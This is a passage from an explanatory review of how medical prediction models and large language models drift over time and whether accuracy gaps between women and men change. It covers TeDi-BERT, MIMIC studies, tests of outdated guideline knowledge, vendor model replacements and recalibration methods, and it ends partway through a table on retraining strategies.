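L(words) is the error in predicting hidden words, L(period) is the classifier's error in telling old abstracts from new ones, and L(anchor) is the distance from the frozen copy. Because of the minus sign, BERT's loss falls when the classifier's error rises. If the classifier gives an old abstract an 80% probability of being old, L(period) is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. If BERT changes the embedding so that the classifier can no longer tell old from new, the probability is 50% and L(period) rises to 0.69.

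This objective could be met by moving old abstracts towards new ones or new ones towards old, since the classifier would fail either way. The researchers tested the direction separately by giving old abstracts more weight in training. Performance got worse on both clinical tasks, which is some evidence that the newer text was more useful.

### Equal gains for women and men

The researchers tested the embeddings on the same two MIMIC-III tasks as in the 2022 study. The prediction networks received the names of diagnoses and, for readmission, medications, but no hospital notes. The comparison model was a BERT of the same size, trained to predict hidden words in all the 2010–2018 abstracts.

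| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, AUROC: ordinary medical BERT | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Readmission, AUROC: TeDi-BERT | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Length of stay, average error in days: ordinary medical BERT | 4.62 | 4.60 | +0.02 |
| Length of stay, average error in days: TeDi-BERT | 4.56 | 4.54 | +0.02 |

TeDi-BERT was better for both sexes on both tasks, with P values below 0.001. But women and men gained equally in the reported figures, so neither gap narrowed, and the figures do not support the paper's claim that TeDi-BERT achieved "lower gender performance gaps". Rounding could hide a small change in the gaps, but the P values do not test for one because they compare the two models within each sex.

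For length of stay, the original gap between women and men was only 0.02 days, or about half an hour, and the 95% confidence intervals were almost identical (4.50 to 4.74 days for women and 4.50 to 4.71 for men). TeDi-BERT improved the result by about an hour and a half for each sex.

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky present the gain for men as a strength, because many methods for reducing bias make predictions less accurate for one group and theirs did not. They suggest that men benefited because trials had improved in other ways too. They also report particularly large improvements in length-of-stay predictions for women from ethnic minorities. The gap may have narrowed for those women, but the groups are small. In the MIMIC-III data that Zhang and colleagues used, about 81% of patients were white.

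A simpler explanation for the equal gains is that TeDi-BERT was a better language model. Its error in predicting hidden words was 2.65, compared with 3.29 for the ordinary medical BERT, even though it was also trained on two other objectives. Better embeddings of diseases and drugs would improve predictions for everyone. Researchers could check this by labelling abstracts "old" and "new" at random and repeating the training. If the gains remained, they would have little to do with the age of the abstracts.

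### Erasing gender information

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky argue against the common approach of removing gender from embeddings, because a patient's sex affects which diseases are likely and how they appear, and removing it discards that medical information. To test this, they repeatedly removed the directions in the ordinary medical BERT's embeddings that separated the 2,500 most feminine disease and drug names from the 2,500 most masculine. A simple classifier's accuracy in identifying a word's gender fell from 93% to 37%.

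Predictions got worse on both tasks. For length of stay, the altered embeddings did worse than a BERT with no medical training. This kind of erasure can therefore be harmful, but not necessarily because the prediction networks needed to know the patient's sex. In the 2022 study, the length-of-stay network received sex as a separate input. If the later network did too, it still had that information, and the damage was to the embeddings of diseases and drugs. The researchers suggest that the procedure may have destroyed other parts of the words' meaning.

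A less drastic method had a different result. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (Minot, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) ranked words by how differently they were used in notes about women and men, then deleted the most gendered ones. Deleting a small or moderate amount of gendered language barely reduced a model's ability to identify health conditions. The first words deleted included "she" and "gentleman", which add little once the diagnosis is clear. But "hysterectomy" also ranked high, and heavier deletion made many notes much shorter. How much removing gendered language harms a model's performance therefore depends on whether the method removes pronouns or medical content. Neither experiment shows that removing gender information makes a model fairer as medical practice changes.

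### Balancing the patients and removing parts of the method

Women made up 44% of the patients used to train the prediction networks, and this imbalance could have caused the gaps. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky tried three ways of raising the share to 50%. They removed men at random, created 3,711 artificial records by combining those of similar women, and generated the same number of records with a neural network.

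Removing men made predictions worse for both sexes on both tasks, probably because the networks had less data. Adding either kind of artificial record improved readmission predictions for both sexes. For length of stay, combining records made predictions worse, and generating them made no significant difference. TeDi-BERT did better than the ordinary medical BERT under all three methods. Balancing therefore does not replace better embeddings. However, women's share was already 44%, and balancing might matter more for a much smaller group.

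The researchers also trained TeDi-BERT without the anchor. This version predicted hidden words about as well as the full model, but it was the worst of all the models at ranking pairs of medical concepts by how closely they are related. The test compared each model's ranking with that of a BERT trained on abstracts from 2020. The full TeDi-BERT came closest, which the researchers took as evidence that it had captured trends over time. However, they had chosen the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 because those weights gave the best result on this measure, so the comparison is biased in TeDi-BERT's favour and the clinical tasks are a fairer test.

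### Why the experiment does not measure drift

The shifted dates in MIMIC-III do not preserve the order in which different patients were treated. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky divided the patients at random, and their results combine all years.

The patients were in hospital between 2001 and 2012, before any of the abstracts in the "new" group appeared, and most of the training text appeared after their stays. To find out whether a model becomes outdated, researchers would train it on older text and test it on more recent patients.

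The researchers say they trained on abstracts instead of hospital notes partly because the notes' dates are shuffled, and partly because MIMIC-III reflects the habits of a single hospital, while trials come from many places. They also found that several real-world trends quickly showed up in the abstracts.

Their method assumes that newer text is a better guide to women's health. The share of women in trials rose significantly between the two periods, but Rios and colleagues found that many gender associations in medical papers had not declined. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky acknowledge that recent trials still include too few women and that TeDi-BERT may do worse on diseases that researchers have hardly studied in women. They call the method a proxy for reducing bias and recommend testing more direct approaches.

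The method could also make a model worse at adapting to changes in medicine, a risk the researchers also mention. Mention of a new disease or treatment is one of the clearest signs that an abstract is recent, so training BERT to hide an abstract's age may obscure that information.

Finally, the model was tiny, with two layers and 128 numbers per embedding. The team chose it because small models need less computing power, and they cite evidence that models of this size learn trends over time about as well as a standard BERT. They saw a similar pattern when they used larger versions to predict length of stay. The result may still not apply to today's large language models, which researchers usually test for outdated knowledge by asking them medical questions.

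### Experiments with dated hospital notes

MIMIC-IV removes one of these obstacles because it places each note in a three-year period. In *Time Matters*, Liu, He and Huang (2024) used 331,794 notes from 2008 to 2019 and trained BERT models to predict which of the 50 most common diagnosis codes each patient had received. They divided the notes into four periods, kept the same number from each, and tested the models on notes from every period.

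Like Ji and colleagues, they measured each model's loss in performance against a model trained on the test period itself. Performance dropped in nearly all cases, usually by more when the training and test periods were further apart. The drop was largest when a model trained on 2017–2019 notes was tested on notes from 2008–2010. A model did best on notes from its own time, so newer training text was not always better.

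The researchers also measured how much the text had changed. The similarity of average embeddings correlated more strongly with the change in performance (0.86 for one common type of embedding) than the overlap in words did (0.68). Changes in meaning and topic may therefore matter more than new words, but four periods give only a few comparisons, and these are not independent of one another.

Some of the loss may come from changes in billing rather than in the notes, because the diagnosis codes changed in 2015, in the middle of the third period. Liu, He and Huang converted the old codes to new ones, but an automatic conversion cannot reproduce how hospital staff would have coded the same patient under the new system.

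*Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) used the same notes to test a way of updating an old model. It reports F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 100 for a perfect model. A model trained on the earliest notes scored 55.4 on notes from its own period and 47.4 on notes from 2017–2019. A model trained on the later notes scored 62.1 on them. The old model's score was therefore 8 points lower on the later notes than on notes from its own period, but almost 15 points lower than the new model's.

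Their method, KARITA, selects new notes for which the old model's predictions are uncertain or that contain unusual content or terms. It then finds the most similar old notes, replaces some of their medical terms with synonyms from a standard medical vocabulary, and trains the model further on these altered notes. This raised the score on the later notes to 60.2, while another updating method in the same comparison lowered it to 40.4.

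Neither paper reports results separately for women and men. Other studies do compare patient groups in MIMIC-IV. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) measures the sensitivity of three language models for patients of different sexes, ages, races and insurance types. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compares four models that predict disease from notes. On one fairness measure, women fared better than men by 0.12 to 0.20 in three of the models and worse by 0.10 in the fourth. That paper also plots accuracy across three-month windows, but the windows show how far ahead a model is predicting, not when the patient was treated.

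Researchers could use existing data to combine the two kinds of study. They would train models on the same number of notes from each period, test each model on later notes, and report the results separately for women and men at every step. They would need several models because the direction of the sex gap can depend on the model. They could also have doctors diagnose a sample of patients from the notes alone, to separate changes in how doctors write from changes in how hospitals assign codes.

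## Tests of large language models on outdated medical knowledge and patient sex

In the TeDi-BERT experiments, researchers chose which years of text their model learned from. A hospital that uses a large general model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, usually rents it from the vendor and can't choose the years of its training text. Several studies have tested these models for outdated medical knowledge, and others have tested whether their answers depend on a patient's sex or race.

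### How a general language model goes out of date

A frozen risk score goes out of date as patients and records change. A language model also contains medical advice from its training text, which can go out of date after the training cutoff, the date when the vendor stopped adding text. In 2024, for example, a European urology guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for a urinary tract cancer. The 2025 version dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that use, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). A model with a 2024 cutoff would contain only the old advice.

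A model can also give old advice when newer advice was published before its training cutoff. Papers and websites have had years to repeat a guideline from 2012, but only months to repeat one published just before the cutoff. The training text may therefore contain many more copies of the older recommendation, often with nothing to mark it as old.

Finally, the vendor can change or replace a rented language model without the hospital retraining anything, whereas a risk score changes when somebody at the hospital updates it.

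### Accepting advice that has changed

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell current from outdated advice. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote an "outdated" version of each. For example, some versions named a different treatment, and others moved a diagnostic threshold or changed "may consider" to "should recommend".

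A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the others added a complication, such as the patient's self-diagnosis or ethnic background. The test, DriftMedQA, has 195 × 2 × 11 = 4,290 scenarios, and a model must accept or reject the advice in each one. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Ministral-8B.

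GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 40% of the outdated advice. Its average of 65% was the highest of the seven models, compared with 50% for a model that accepted everything. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but its average was no higher than 60%, so it accepted at most about 40% of the current advice.

Models also gave contradictory answers, accepting both the current and outdated versions of a recommendation. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current versions and about 60% of the outdated ones, so it must have accepted both in at least half of the pairs.

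The outdated guidelines were invented, so these errors may come from a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads rather than from old training text. The article reports results by type of guideline change, not by complication, so it does not show whether mentioning a patient's ethnicity made the answers worse. None of the complications concerned the patient's sex.

Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was retrieval, in which a program searched the 195 current recommendations for the two most similar to the question and added them to it. The program found the right recommendation 92% of the time. The second was further training on pairs of answers, which made a model more likely to accept the current version and less likely to accept the outdated one. They had the resources to train only Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B.

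Retrieval led every model that received it to accept more of the current advice. But Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B also accepted more of the outdated advice, possibly because it resembled the retrieved text. For Llama-3-8B, the share of pairs with a contradiction rose from 45% to 70% with retrieval alone. It was 43% with further training alone and 26% with both. For Ministral-8B, it rose from 34% to 40% with retrieval and fell to 10% with both. (These shares leave out pairs in which a model rejected both versions.)

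The combined result is probably close to a best case, because the retrieval library held the exact recommendation for every scenario and training continued until the models got all 195 pairs right. The study does not show how the trained models would handle a guideline change that was missing from their training.

### Accuracy by the date of the guideline

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test from real revisions to medical guidelines. They searched a public archive of biomedical papers for successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. One language model then picked out recommendations that had changed, and another checked them. The resulting 721 multiple-choice questions each offered the newer recommendation, the older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

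| Model | Chose newer advice | Chose older advice | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 25% | 6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 54% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 37% |

The other nine models were GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and two smaller versions of MedGemma. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to 60%.

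GPT-5 chose the older recommendation 15% of the time and the two wrong answers combined 3% of the time. The older recommendations had actually been in force, so this result is stronger evidence that outdated text causes errors than the DriftMedQA results are.

All the models were less accurate on more recent guidelines. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because newer advice appears less often in training text. Part of the decline could also come from the questions, which cover different diseases each year and may be harder for recent years. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that a model reliably gives the recommendations of every guideline published before its cutoff.

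When asked what the guideline had recommended in a named earlier year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on newer advice. In a further test, the researchers varied the year from 2000 to 2026 and asked whether a recommendation agreed with the guideline in force that year. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right time for 3.6% of guideline revisions and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and MedGemma-4B never did. These errors matter when a doctor uses a model to review old records, because a treatment that looks wrong today may have been standard at the time.

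Guan and colleagues also gave two of the models access to ToolUniverse and Biomni, software that lets a model search biomedical sources.

| | Accuracy on newer advice | Accuracy on older advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
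| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

The paper does not explain why both models score higher here without tools than in the main test, so these figures should be compared only with one another. Searching with ToolUniverse helped GPT-5, but most of the other changes were small and two were declines. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly after a web search added other pages. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that when information conflicts, a model may stick to outdated training knowledge or rely too heavily on a flawed document. Guan and colleagues did not test further training.

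OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, and these results do not show how well those models perform.

### Hospital patients from different periods

In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues trained T5, an older and much smaller language model, to answer biomedical questions. It lost accuracy when they trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, but not significantly when they trained it on later questions and tested it on earlier ones. They suggested that the arrival of Covid-19 explained the difference. The result cannot be assumed to hold for models such as GPT-5.

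Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built MR-Bench from MIMIC-IV to test whether models remain accurate as medical practice changes. They drew 250 hospital admissions at random from each of four periods. The model has to fill in medication missing from a patient's prescription list in one task and choose the patient's procedures in the other. Each question has eight options, and some of the wrong drugs interact dangerously with the right one.

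GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy (64%), followed by Gemini 3.0 Pro (61%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (59%), Qwen3-max (56%) and GPT-4o (51%). The best of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B, reached 44%. These averages combine all four periods and both sexes, so they do not show whether any model did worse on later patients or on women.

Splitting the results by sex would not settle the second question. If half of each period's patients were women, chance alone would typically shift the measured change in the sex gap between two periods by 8 or 9 percentage points.

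The correct answers also come from what doctors did at the time, so a model that applied today's guideline to a patient from 2009 could lose marks for giving better advice.

### Answers that change with the patient's sex or race

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 patient cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-chat, and ran every question ten times.

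The researchers first left out the patient's sex and made the models guess it. GPT-4o mini guessed "female" in 70% of answers, DeepSeek-chat in 61%, Claude in 59% and Gemini in 36%. All four always guessed "female" for psychiatry and "male" for cardiology. However, the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so the figure for a specialty usually reflects repeated answers to one or two cases. When the models were allowed to decline, GPT-4o mini always declined, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of answers.

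The researchers then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for women and men differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The study does not report how much two lists for the same sex would have differed. Chance probably explains some of the difference, because the lists for women and men became less alike when the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random. The researchers did not judge which list was better, so the results do not show that the models were less accurate for either sex.

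Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six models on 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Two of the models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B, were built for medicine. The other four, GPT-4o mini, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, were general models. The researchers placed a short description before each question, making the patient a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and compared the answer with the one given without a description. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) changed when a description was added.

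This figure is weak evidence of bias. The description often gave the patient's age as 45, which could contradict the question. For example, one description of a 45-year-old white man came before a text about a 25-year-old woman. The researchers also used a setting that makes answers vary, and they did not report how often an answer changed when they repeated the same question. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The rates for individual models range from 16% for MedGemma 27B to 59% for OpenBioLLM 8B and average 36%, which should match the overall rate because every model answered the same number of questions.

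The missing comparison can be written as

excess change = share of answers that change with a new description − share that change when the same question is repeated

Young and Matthews (2026) measured both terms in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, some with more than one setting. The models rated patients' pain and decided on opioids in cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. In most of the cases, the excess was typically half a percentage point and never exceeded about four.

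None of the researchers' 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the differences in pain ratings between women and men had no consistent direction. The evidence on opioids is less precise. In the smaller of their two studies, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

These results cover only pain treatment, so they do not rule out sex differences in diagnosis. They show that a raw count of changed answers can make bias look much larger than it is. All three studies tested each model at a single point in time, so none of them measures fairness drift.

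### When the vendor replaces the model

The clearest repeated bias test of models rented from vendors comes from outside medicine. In September 2025, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, first asked four models how much to invest in a start-up company while varying the founder's gender, origin and university. A year later, vendors had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name, but its overall pattern of biases had changed. Vendors' promised notice periods ranged from nothing to six months.

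The table gives the difference between the average amounts for women and men, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A positive value means more money for women.

| Vendor | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.18 | GPT-4.1: 0.22 | GPT-4.1: 0.18 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.22 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.25 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.19 | V4 Pro: 0.54 | V4 Pro: 0.54 |
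| Mistral | Large 2411: 0.07 | Large 2512: 0.19 | Large 2512: 0.15 |

The increase between DeepSeek's two models is unlikely to be due to chance, because it remained significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-4.1 changed no more over the year than it did over the following five weeks. Mistral's apparent increase arose mostly because the newer model's amounts varied much less. The difference in euros was a little over 7,000 in September of both years.

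From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a larger gender difference. An organisation that kept requesting the old model could have received the new model's answers without noticing.

The same thing could happen to a hospital's chatbot, or to an AI scribe that runs on a rented model. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may describe a different model from the one in use. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), an update can make individual answers worse while average performance improves. If the worse answers mainly concerned women, the accuracy gap between women and men would grow even as the average improved. Nobody appears to have measured this for a medical model.

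### An experiment that would combine the two questions

No published study appears to have tested whether language models handle changed guidelines less accurately for women than for men, or whether such a gap changes between model versions.

Some tests cover outdated medical advice but do not show whether it affects one sex more than the other. *WHBench* (2026) includes questions on which models may give outdated advice, such as how often to screen for cervical cancer. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), outdated guidelines or treatment advice accounted for 13 recorded failures, or 13.5%. Both cover only women's health, so they offer no comparison with men. *SentryLine* (2026) includes 405 test conversations about changing guidelines for breast and prostate cancer. Comparing results for the two cancers would not isolate the effect of sex, because the diseases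 and their guidelines also differ.

Q-Pain, a set of pain cases from 2021, is the closest thing to a repeated medical bias test. Its developers found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients of some race and gender combinations differently. When Young and Matthews gave 50 of the cases to newer models, they found no such differences that remained significant after their study-wide correction. But they also changed the instructions and the statistical analysis, and the cases do not test knowledge of new guidelines.

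A direct experiment would start with real guideline changes that apply equally to women and men, along with similar recommendations that have not changed. Researchers would write each case twice, altering only the patient's sex, and ask every question several times to measure random variation. They would then calculate

extra gap = (women − men, changed advice) − (women − men, unchanged advice)

where each term is the share of correct answers. An extra gap below zero would mean that changed advice puts women at a particular disadvantage. Suppose there are 400 recommendations of each kind, and the model gets only one of the two versions of a case right 10% of the time. The experiment could then reliably detect an extra gap of about 6 percentage points.

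Changes in medical knowledge that concern one sex would need a separate analysis. For example, a test question could describe a woman whose troponin is above the newer limit for women but below the older limit used for both sexes. A model that relied on the older limit would miss the raised level.

Researchers would repeat the experiment whenever a vendor replaced its model. They would need new questions each time, because the old ones might be in the new model's training text. They could also test the same unchanged, downloaded model on every set of questions. If that model's accuracy also fell, the new questions were probably harder.

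## Comparing ways to update or adapt a model

A hospital with an outdated model can leave it unchanged, correct its predicted risks, retrain it, or rebuild it on a different foundation. Correcting the average risk requires little more than a count of recent outcomes, while retraining requires the full records of many recent patients. Small groups have few recent patients and even fewer outcomes, which limits how much the more thorough methods can help them. Few studies have compared these options by patient group as records change over time.

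### Correcting the average risk

In the earlier troponin example, a frozen model predicted heart attacks in 4% of 10,000 women and 8% of 10,000 men. Under the new troponin limit, doctors recorded heart attacks in 6% of the women and 8% of the men.

If a hospital leaves the model unchanged, it needs no new data and the predictions for men stay accurate, but those for women remain a third too low. Waiting can still be sensible if the new records are unreliable, for instance because the hospital labels every woman above the new limit as a heart attack patient.

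The smallest update multiplies every predicted risk by the overall O:E ratio, here 1,400/1,200 or 7/6.

| | Women: predicted risk | Women: O:E | Men: predicted risk | Men: O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0% | 1.50 | 8.0% | 1.00 |
| One correction for everyone (× 7/6) | 4.7% | 1.29 | 9.3% | 0.86 |
| Separate corrections (women × 1.5, men × 1) | 6.0% | 1.00 | 8.0% | 1.00 |

After the shared correction, the model predicts 467 heart attacks in women and 933 in men. The total of 1,400 is correct, but the prediction for women is still 22% too low, and the prediction for men, which had been right, is now 17% too high. Checking only the overall ratio would miss both errors.

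These errors affect who gets flagged. With a threshold of 10%, a man whose predicted risk rises from 9% to 10.5% is flagged, although nothing about men's heart attacks has changed. A woman whose predicted risk rises from 7% to 8.2% is not flagged, but if the new limit raised every woman's chance of a diagnosis by half, her actual risk would be 10.5%.

The shared factor is an average of the groups' O:E ratios, weighted by each group's share of the expected outcomes:

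shared factor = (1/3 × 1.5) + (2/3 × 1.0) = 7/6

If women accounted for only 5% of expected heart attacks, the factor would be 1.025, and their O:E ratio would improve only from 1.50 to 1.46. The factor therefore barely helps a small group when a change affects only that group. It also adjusts the small group's predictions unnecessarily when a change affects only the majority, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

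A shared correction has the advantage of working with few outcomes. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang applied a score from one survey wave to later ones. When the error was mainly in the average risk, correcting the average was more reliable than refitting the whole score to a limited number of current outcomes. They recommend the simplest update that addresses the observed drift. In the heart attack example, the choice of update depends on whether the hospital looks at drift overall or in each sex.

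### Recalibrating the whole range of risks

A model can be right on average but too extreme, with high predictions that are too high and low ones that are too low. The standard remedy has two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Changing a moves all predictions up or down, and a value of b between 0 and 1 pulls high and low predictions towards each other. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, can fit any curve that never falls. Both methods need enough outcomes among low-risk and high-risk patients.

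Recalibration of this kind can correct the O:E ratios for both sexes and still give some men and women the wrong predicted risk. For example, suppose nearly all the women have predicted risks close to 4% and nearly all the men close to 8%. The formula doesn't use sex, but it can raise 4% to 6% and leave 8% unchanged, which brings both ratios to about 1.0. The few men with a predicted risk of 4% then get 6%, which is too high, and the few women with 8% stay there although their risk is closer to 12%.

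*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) applied the two-number method to four scores in African migrants, middle-aged people in Soweto and participants in a Swedish health programme. After recalibration, the ratios of expected to observed cases approached 1 in every cohort, as the method intends. However, one score, FINDRISK, had the smallest average error of the four among the migrants and the Swedish participants but the largest in Soweto.

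A correction can also work less well in a second set of patients. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026), recalibrating the White version of the Pooled Cohort Equations improved predictions for both sexes and all ethnic groups in one Singapore cohort. In another, the recalibrated version did better than the original but still misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

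Among US veterans, as Davis and colleagues found, whether shared recalibration narrowed the gaps between women and men depended on the outcome.

### Separate corrections for each group

Multiplying women's risks by 1.5 and leaving men's unchanged makes both totals right. It also changes how patients are ranked, because a woman can now rank above a man who used to have a higher predicted risk. The overall AUROC can therefore change, although the AUROC within each sex stays the same.

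The correction raises every woman's predicted risk by half, whether or not the new limit affects her. In the example, the 200 additional women had milder signs than the others, so the corrected predictions would be too high for women with typical signs and still too low for women with mild ones.

Separate corrections are also noisier. For 500 women, the model might predict 20 heart attacks and the hospital record about 30, but chance would typically move the recorded count by about five. The estimated factor would usually fall between about 1.2 and 1.8. For a minority group of 100 women, it would usually fall between 0.9 and 2.1. For a group that small, the shared factor of 7/6 could produce smaller errors, even though it is known to be too low. A compromise is to average the group's own factor with the shared one, giving the group's own factor more weight as the group records more outcomes.

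Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) used far more data in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, where they adapted a recalibration algorithm for the Pooled Cohort Equations and a fracture score. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026), they had more than a million people for each score and required at least 5,000 per group. With an outcome rate of 6%, a group of 5,000 would have about 300 outcomes, and chance would typically move the group's correction by about 6%. All the data came from one health provider, Clalit in Israel, according to the same review, so the study does not show how well the corrections would work elsewhere.

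Such groups overlap. For example, an Asian woman is in the groups "Asian", "women" and "Asian women". An algorithm called multicalibration handles this overlap by making many small corrections. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) used the following version.

1. The researchers list the groups, including combinations such as Asian women.
2. The algorithm divides each group into bands by predicted risk, such as 0% to 10%.
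3. It looks for a band in which the average prediction differs from the outcome rate by more than one percentage point, and corrects the predictions there.
4. It repeats the search, because correcting one group can upset another that shares some of its members.
5. It stops when every band passes, ignoring any that contain less than 0.1% of the patients.

The last rule prevents the algorithm from fitting chance patterns, but it also leaves the smallest groups without a correction of their own. The fixed margin of one percentage point also allows larger relative errors in groups with lower risk. An error of one point gives an O:E ratio of 1.05 in a group with an outcome rate of 20% and an average prediction of 19%, but a ratio of 2.0 in a group with a rate of 2% and an average prediction of 1%. In the heart attack example, the algorithm could stop once women's average prediction reached 5%,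 which is still a sixth too low. *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2023) addresses this problem by limiting the error as a percentage of the risk instead.

Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested whether correcting models for patient groups in one population still helps when the models are used in a different population. They used multiaccuracy, a simpler alternative to multicalibration that requires predictions to be right on average in each group, without dividing the group into risk bands. One experiment simulated a change of both place and time, and the other simulated migration. On average, the correction reduced the mean calibration error by 71.8% and the variance of the error by 70.7%.

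This is encouraging evidence for group recalibration, but averages can hide a group whose predictions it made worse. The first experiment also cannot separate the effect of time from that of place. A correction made before a new troponin limit takes effect would not account for that limit, so a change that alters one group's diagnoses would still require a new correction.

### Using sex or race in the correction

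A program needs each patient's group as an input to apply separate corrections. Most heart attack models already use the patient's sex. Using race is more controversial, because a separate factor for Black patients has the same form as the race multiplier in the old kidney equation. The hospital would also have to decide which correction to apply to patients with no recorded race.

*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) objects to adjusting a model without considering why it is miscalibrated. One of its examples is the Framingham heart disease score, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the score's average risk factors and disease rate with those of the new populations, but did not discuss why the score had failed for these groups in particular.

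The cause matters because a group's O:E ratio can be wrong even when the predictions are right. If doctors miss heart attacks in women, a model that correctly estimates women's true risk will appear to predict too many. Recalibrating it would lower women's predicted risks to match records that omit the missed diagnoses. Group recalibration assumes that the records represent the patients properly, as does the analysis of subgroup gaps by Pfohl and colleagues.

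### Retraining on recent data or on all data

Retraining can change how a model uses its inputs, so a retrained model could reflect that mild signs in a woman now more often lead to a heart attack diagnosis. A modest form of retraining keeps the same inputs and estimates new weights for them. *Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations* (2020) reports this approach in a nationwide registry. The original Pooled Cohort Equations considerably underestimated risk there. Recalibration improved them, and new weights brought them close to perfect calibration. A single hospital would have far fewer outcomes for estimating the weights.

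Choosing how many years of data to retrain on involves a trade-off. If a hospital uses five years of data and the new troponin limit applied only in the last one, the recorded heart attack rate among women in the training data is 4.4%. A model that learned this rate would have an O:E ratio of 1.36 for women. Training on the last year alone would give the right average rate, but the model would have only about a quarter as many heart attacks among women to learn from. The hospital could avoid this trade-off by relabelling past patients under the new limit, where their blood results allow it.

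In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared retraining strategies by patient group. They used four public US datasets containing about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, defined as more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours each.

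The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one. They compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on a random subset of all past data, and retraining on all past data. The random subset was about the size of one batch. They tested each model on the next batch and on a fixed tenth of the patients.

The table gives AUROC and the absolute difference in sensitivity between groups (in percentage points). The four AUROC values in each row come from separate analyses for sex, age, education and income. Education and income refer to the patient's caregiver or household.

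| | AUROC | Sex gap | Age gap | Education gap | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
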